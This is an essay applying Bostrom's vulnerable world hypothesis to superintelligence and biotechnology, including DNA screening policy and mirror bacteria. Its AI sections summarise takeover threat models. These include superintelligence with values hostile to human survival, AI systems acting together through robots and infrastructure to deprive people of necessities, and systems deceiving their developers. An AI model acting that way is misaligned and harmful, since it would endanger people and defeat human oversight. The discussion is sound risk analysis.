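Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for black in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As *IABIED Book Review* summarises it, their argument is that general intelligence is powerful and engineers will probably build it into machines. Giving a superintelligence human values is extremely difficult, and by default it would have strange values that are incompatible with human survival. The people who build the first one could cause this without malice, simply by being less competent than the task requires. Humanity's default path therefore ends in extinction. If this is right, superintelligence is black even on the version of Bostrom's hypothesis that requires extinction.

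William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use "default" differently from Bostrom. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* finds reasonable arguments that an AI takeover is the default outcome, meaning the outcome without concerted efforts to prevent it. Bostrom's default is the semi-anarchic condition, in which people can still do a lot of safety research. If AI companies learned to control superintelligence through ordinary research, with no treaty and no mass surveillance, takeover would have been the default in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sense, but superintelligence would not have been a black ball in Bostrom's. Calling it a black ball requires the stronger claim that developers would very probably fail to control it even if they tried, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

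Most AI researchers don't seem to be that pessimistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 of them, in which just over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. A 10 per cent chance isn't "extremely likely", so it would not make a ball black. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers were presumably forecasting what will happen, including any drastic measures that governments take. Someone who expected those measures to work could give a low probability and still think the ball was black.

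It is also unclear what kind of black ball superintelligence would be. FBK Magazine's *The dark side of scientific progress* (2023) first offers AGI as an example of a technology with a hidden risk, then calls the example flawed because companies and countries racing to be first might relax their safety measures. The remedy depends on the kind, since coordination could stop a race between developers who understand the danger but wouldn't help if they all believed their systems were safe.

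Yudkowsky and Soares locate the danger in the system itself. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the amount of power the system confers, whether on a user or on itself, matters more. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it served Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. So showing that AI is unlikely to rebel does not show that it is grey, and Nielsen argues that many people have made the mistake of thinking it does. He adds that much of the work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

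One reader replied that developers could align a superintelligence to a rule against inventing dangerous technologies. That might work for a single system whose owners wanted the rule, but the rule protects people only if every sufficiently powerful system follows it, and in Bostrom's default world some owners would not want it. The same reader argued, more convincingly, that a rebellious AI may not need a new weapon. If AI systems already ran most robots and infrastructure, they could act together to deprive people of basic necessities.

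If the harm comes from users, the earlier test for Type-1 vulnerabilities applies, and limiting access can turn a black ball grey. Limiting access helps little if the harm comes from the system itself, because a single launch may be enough to cause it.

### A colour nobody can see in advance

Other writers withhold judgement. In *Black Marble*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, gilch writes that AGI "may be such an invention" but is not the only candidate. One online essayist compares developing superintelligence to a blindfolded draw in which people will learn the ball's colour only when it is too late to change the outcome.

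Nielsen offers better reasons for expecting this kind of uncertainty, although he is worried. If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence, so we can learn little from it about what a superintelligence might discover. A convincing argument would probably lead people to avert the disaster it predicted. People who can think of a detailed route are usually, and wisely, reluctant to publish it. The lack of a convincing public scenario is therefore weak evidence of safety. It isn't evidence of danger either, since we would also lack such a scenario if there were no danger.

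The blindfold is still an exaggeration, because the balls in Bostrom's amended urn have textures that give clues to their colour. For AI, these clues include tests that catch a system deceiving its developers and any progress in controlling systems more capable than their overseers. They give only partial information, as did the calculations before the first nuclear test.

Drawing the ball would not necessarily reveal its colour, because a black ball makes devastation extremely likely but not certain. If civilisation survived the first ten years of superintelligence, the ball might have been grey, governments might have left the default condition in time, or people might have been lucky.

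### A faster hand

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published before his urn metaphor, Bostrom (2003) wrote that superintelligence would not be "just another technological development", because it would bring explosive progress in every scientific and technological field. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good had called the first "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. If so, AI would be more like a faster hand drawing balls from the urn than a ball itself, and its effect would depend mostly on the colours of the balls it drew.

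Nielsen develops this idea by describing his fear of "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, cheap instructions that would let an individual or small group with ordinary resources do catastrophic damage. These are close to Bostrom's Type-1 black balls, and Nielsen refers readers to his earlier notes on the vulnerable world hypothesis. He thinks people will probably discover such recipes eventually if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence will probably make this happen much sooner. He offers this as an opinion and doesn't argue for it in detail. He adds that some recipes might be "dominant", meaning extremely difficult to defend against whatever other technologies people have.

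MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about speed, but their central term is "grand challenge" rather than "black ball". A grand challenge is a development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. A ball's colour depends on how much harm an invention does by default, so a wonderful invention that people might squander could be a white ball and still be a grand challenge, because so much depends on what people decide to do with it.

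They expect acceleration because worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by humans. On a cautious estimate, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take a 10,000-fold increase in research effort. They project that AI research capacity will grow at least ten-billion-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. Nielsen gives more weight to the objection that science also depends on observations, some of which take a long time. He expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones.

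Human decisions would not speed up to match faster technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if the twentieth century had run ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier. A tenfold speed-up is equivalent to technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

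How much this matters depends on whether the response to each danger speeds up too. Suppose that a century of research produces five dangerous inventions, one every 20 years. Each takes five years to bring under control, and until then it carries a 1 per cent chance of devastation a year. That adds up to 25 years of exposure and a total risk of 22 per cent. Now fit the same research into a decade, so that a dangerous invention arrives every two years:

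| How people respond | Years of exposure, added across inventions | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times faster, because AI speeds up the response as well | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Five years for each invention, all handled in parallel | 25 | 22% |
| Five years for each invention, handled one at a time | 55 | 42% |

In this example, drawing faster doesn't raise the total risk by itself, but it concentrates the risk in fewer years. The total rises if the same governments have too many dangers to deal with at once, and it falls if AI helps with the response. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with rapid progress, not that rapid progress would be worse than slow progress. Nielsen also takes the opposing evidence seriously. Violence between people has fallen over the past four centuries, even as technology gave individuals more power, because norms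 and institutions improved faster than the dangers grew. Good was more hopeful still, opening his 1964 paper with the claim that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Jefftk takes this to mean that Good feared people would destroy themselves without one.

Faster growth could also darken balls already drawn, by making older inventions more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse think today's nuclear arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but that arsenals many times larger would be much more likely to. Even clean energy could do harm at a large enough scale. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, their heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

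MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as high-energy particle physics and drug development. A theorem harms nobody by itself, although it may lead, after many steps, to an invention that does. The uneven acceleration matters more for the order in which dangers and defences arrive. If people could design a dangerous invention on a computer but needed years of trials to develop the protection against it, AI would lengthen the time between the two.

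Researchers could try to withhold dangerous findings until a defence was ready. That goes against what Bostrom calls the scientific ethos, that "every ball must be extracted from the urn as quickly as possible" and shown to everyone. He notes that several US agencies tried and failed to block the publication and use of strong encryption developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Before the Manhattan Project, Szilard did persuade some physicists not to publish on nuclear fission, but others refused because they wanted their work in journals or regarded openness as sacred. Bostrom admits that the record may be misleading, since a secret that scientists kept successfully might never have become public. Faster discovery would probably make restraint less useful, because if AI lets several groups reach the same finding within weeks of one another, one group's silence delays its release by only those weeks.

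## Which colour biotechnology has been given

Bostrom's first example of a dangerous advance, in the abstract of his 2019 article, is do-it-yourself biology tools that might make it easy for anybody with basic training in the subject to kill millions. He also warns that a discovery in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, could suddenly let individuals kill hundreds of millions with readily available materials. He uses "biotech black ball" to mean a possible future invention, not the whole field.

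### One success is enough

Imperfect controls have been good enough to keep nuclear weapons grey. If a terrorist group got past them, it might destroy a city, but civilisation would survive. In the "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, where a single release kills billions, the controls would have to stop every group. Some groups would certainly try. Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

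Suppose that five groups a year try to make such an agent, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success within ten years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. If limits on access stop four of the five groups, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Over a century, however, it is still 87 per cent even with the limits, so they mostly delay the disaster. If each success destroyed only one city, the same limits would prevent four-fifths of the expected deaths for as long as they lasted.

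Bostrom offers his measures for biotechnology as partial protection against some possible black balls. Governments could have a few closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA. They could also discourage do-it-yourself biology by requiring licences, and laboratories that do the riskiest work could background-check and monitor their staff.

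Staff checks would help most in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, when perhaps only specialists in one kind of laboratory could use it. Bostrom thinks these checks might give governments time to introduce more lasting protection before the technique became easy enough for everyone else to use.

### Screening orders for DNA

Researchers commonly order custom DNA online from companies, though they can now make it themselves with benchtop machines. Screening means that the supplier checks who the customer is and whether the requested sequence is dangerous.

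Screening orders for synthetic DNA was long voluntary in the United States. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first issued guidance in 2010. An executive order later made screening a condition of federal funding, but another order reversed this in mid-2025. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for screening to be required by law, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA.

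The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026 and that takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

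Bostrom wanted to keep DNA synthesis machines away from most people. The new policy lets laboratories own them, but new machines must generally run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. This could achieve much of what he wanted with less disruption to research, if the software works.

The larger weakness is that the policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Many suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress could close this gap. Other countries have their own efforts. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American requirements could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

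Biosecurity specialists have given the policy a qualified welcome in comments to the journal *Science*, which 王 (2026) relays in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins regards screening as necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

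*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets of more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Those would be excellent results against a grey threat, but not against bio-doom, because they would still leave gaps.

### Gene editing and the skill barrier

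A 2018 *Vanity Fair* article connected gene editing with the "black ball" hypothesis, a year before *Global Policy* published Bostrom's article. But gene editing is hard to classify by colour. A doctor who corrects a faulty gene and a researcher who makes a virus more contagious may use some of the same tools, yet the doctor's mistake harms one patient and the researcher's could harm millions.

American policy deals with this by judging the result of the research, whatever tools it uses. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways and could seriously harm society. An independent body reviews borderline proposals, and scientists may still develop medical products. The policy states that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh its risks and that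 nobody should do it anywhere. In effect, it treats a few uses of biotechnology as much darker than the rest.

NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* in effect describes synthetic DNA in general as a grey ball. The technology can drive significant progress, but people can misuse it, deliberately or not.

As with AI, biotechnology's benefits don't determine its colour. The better argument for calling it grey is that making a dangerous organism takes skill as well as instructions, and that societies have defences such as vaccines, outbreak monitoring and well-prepared hospitals, which help whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate. Bostrom himself recommends speeding up technologies that detect outbreaks.

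However, an infectious agent can spread by itself, so an attacker may need only one release. The skill barrier may also be temporary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* warns that technical barriers are falling rapidly and that the rules are not keeping pace.

So the case for calling today's biotechnology grey depends heavily on the skill it requires, which AI might reduce. According to 王, the November screening policy came amid growing concern that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create. The July policy on high-risk research sets up a group of government agencies to monitor AI in biology, but it allows purely computational work to continue unless it involves foreign institutions or people that the government considers a concern.

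Official concern does not prove that the barrier has fallen. The AI executives who signed the June letter know their own models well, but they also have an interest in putting the safeguards on someone else's product. A model's high score on a biology exam would not prove much either, because the barrier includes practical work that a beginner can get wrong even with good advice. A more useful test would give beginners harmless laboratory tasks, let half of them use AI, and compare how many in each group finish.

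The size of AI's effect matters, as well as whether it has one. In the example of the five groups, suppose AI doubled each group's chance of success to 4 per cent. Without limits on access, the ten-year risk would rise from 64 to 87 per cent. With limits that stopped four groups in five, it would be 34 per cent. That is nearly twice the 18 per cent expected with the same limits but no AI, though still far below the 64 per cent expected with neither. Moderate help from AI would therefore make screening more valuable. AI may also strengthen the defences, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that this deserves at least as much attention as the threat.

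### Mirror bacteria as a test case

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known life uses right-handed building blocks for its DNA and left-handed ones for its proteins. A mirror bacterium would be a cell with every such molecule reversed. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

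In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report on the risks. Several of them had hoped to make such organisms. The scientists fear that immune systems, which recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, would fail to stop a mirror infection. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might fail too. The Debrief quotes the report's conclusion that it is plausible, "even likely", that sufficiently robust mirror bacteria could spread unchecked and infect an unprecedented range of species, including humans.

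Estimates of when anyone could make mirror life are rough. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) puts it 10 to 30 years away, even if researchers were working on it, and none are known to be. The United Nations University, summarising a brief by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, reports that most expect it to be at least a decade away. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote a further warning in 2025, explains that scientists lack both the mirror versions of everything a cell needs and a method for assembling a living cell from scratch.

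Some scientists doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence that mirror cells could evade the immune system isn't strong. In some animal studies, short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. He also said that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects drug-resistant germs to be a greater threat.

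These objections are serious, but they don't refute the warning. An immune response to a short chain of amino acids may not mean that the body could clear a whole living bacterium. Antibiotics might save patients in hospital, but nobody could treat every forest and wild animal. Expert opinion has also moved towards concern. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the biologist George Church initially told *WIRED* in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect us. He later signed the 2024 warning. The same post accepts that the threat might be much smaller, or insignificant.

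If the warning is right and mirror bacteria become so easy to make that somebody, under the default condition, almost certainly will, they would be a black ball in Bostrom's sense. A malicious release would make this a Type-1 vulnerability, while an accidental release by well-meaning scientists who had wrongly judged the bacteria safe would make it Type-0. The UN advisers expect further progress to make the work cheaper and simpler, which would widen the range of people who might try.

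There is little reason to race to make mirror bacteria. Oehm describes them as "not very useful, but very dangerous", so companies would give up little by agreeing not to make them. A developer who waits to build superintelligence, by contrast, may lose an enormous prize. Restraint should therefore be easier with mirror bacteria, although their lack of usefulness would not deter the apocalyptic residual, who are attracted by the danger.

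If the threat is real, scientists recognised this ball before anyone drew it, which Bostrom's amended urn allows. The first warnings date from 1992, according to BBC Science Focus, but a large group did not examine the danger closely until three decades later. Unlike Szilard in the "easy nukes" story, the group could discuss it openly because the organism was still so hard to make.

If researchers refrained from creating mirror bacteria, the colour would remain uncertain, because nobody would find out what the bacteria do in the wild. Researchers can still learn something without creating them, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. Being able to detect mirror life would also help, and Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports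 that this may now be possible.

### Mirror molecules and where to stop

Individual mirror molecules are a much lighter ball than mirror bacteria. They cannot reproduce, and the body breaks them down more slowly than ordinary molecules, which could make them good medicines. They may also be useful in diagnostic tests and new materials. Ordinary biology handles mirror molecules badly, which partly explains their advantages and also makes mirror bacteria frightening. If Perrin is right that immune systems often respond strongly to mirror molecules, the bacteria would be less dangerous, but some of the medicines might also be less useful.

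Mirror molecules look white or pale grey by their direct effects. But better methods for making them also bring mirror bacteria closer, because they supply more of the ingredients for a mirror cell. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, separates mirror components from anything that can replicate itself, so that regulating self-replicating systems need not stifle work on the components.

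Scientists disagree most about the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. It could make mirror medicines easier to manufacture, but it would remove a major obstacle to mirror life. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would prefer that nobody made one but could accept one that was never put into a cell. Others see a useful tool that is still far from a living organism. The mirror ribosome is the best example of a grey ball in this field because it has a real benefit and its main danger is what it would make possible.

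Oehm advises against drawing the line just before the final bad outcome, because even a small breach would then put the world at risk. That is a good argument for stopping well short of a complete cell. At a 2026 meeting in Geneva, Gérard Escher, an adviser to the science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping frameworks that try to anticipate every danger (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). A narrow line drawn early would fit both views. A ban on mirror ribosomes might be such a line, though it would mean losing some of the medical benefit.

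Governments have so far acted mainly against the organisms themselves. The US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for dangerous research that includes creating mirror organisms, but it acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants international safeguards in place well before mirror life becomes possible, and a working group at the Carnegie Endowment is drafting recommendations for preventing it. As of July 2026, a global moratorium, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of long stretches of mirror DNA were all still proposals.
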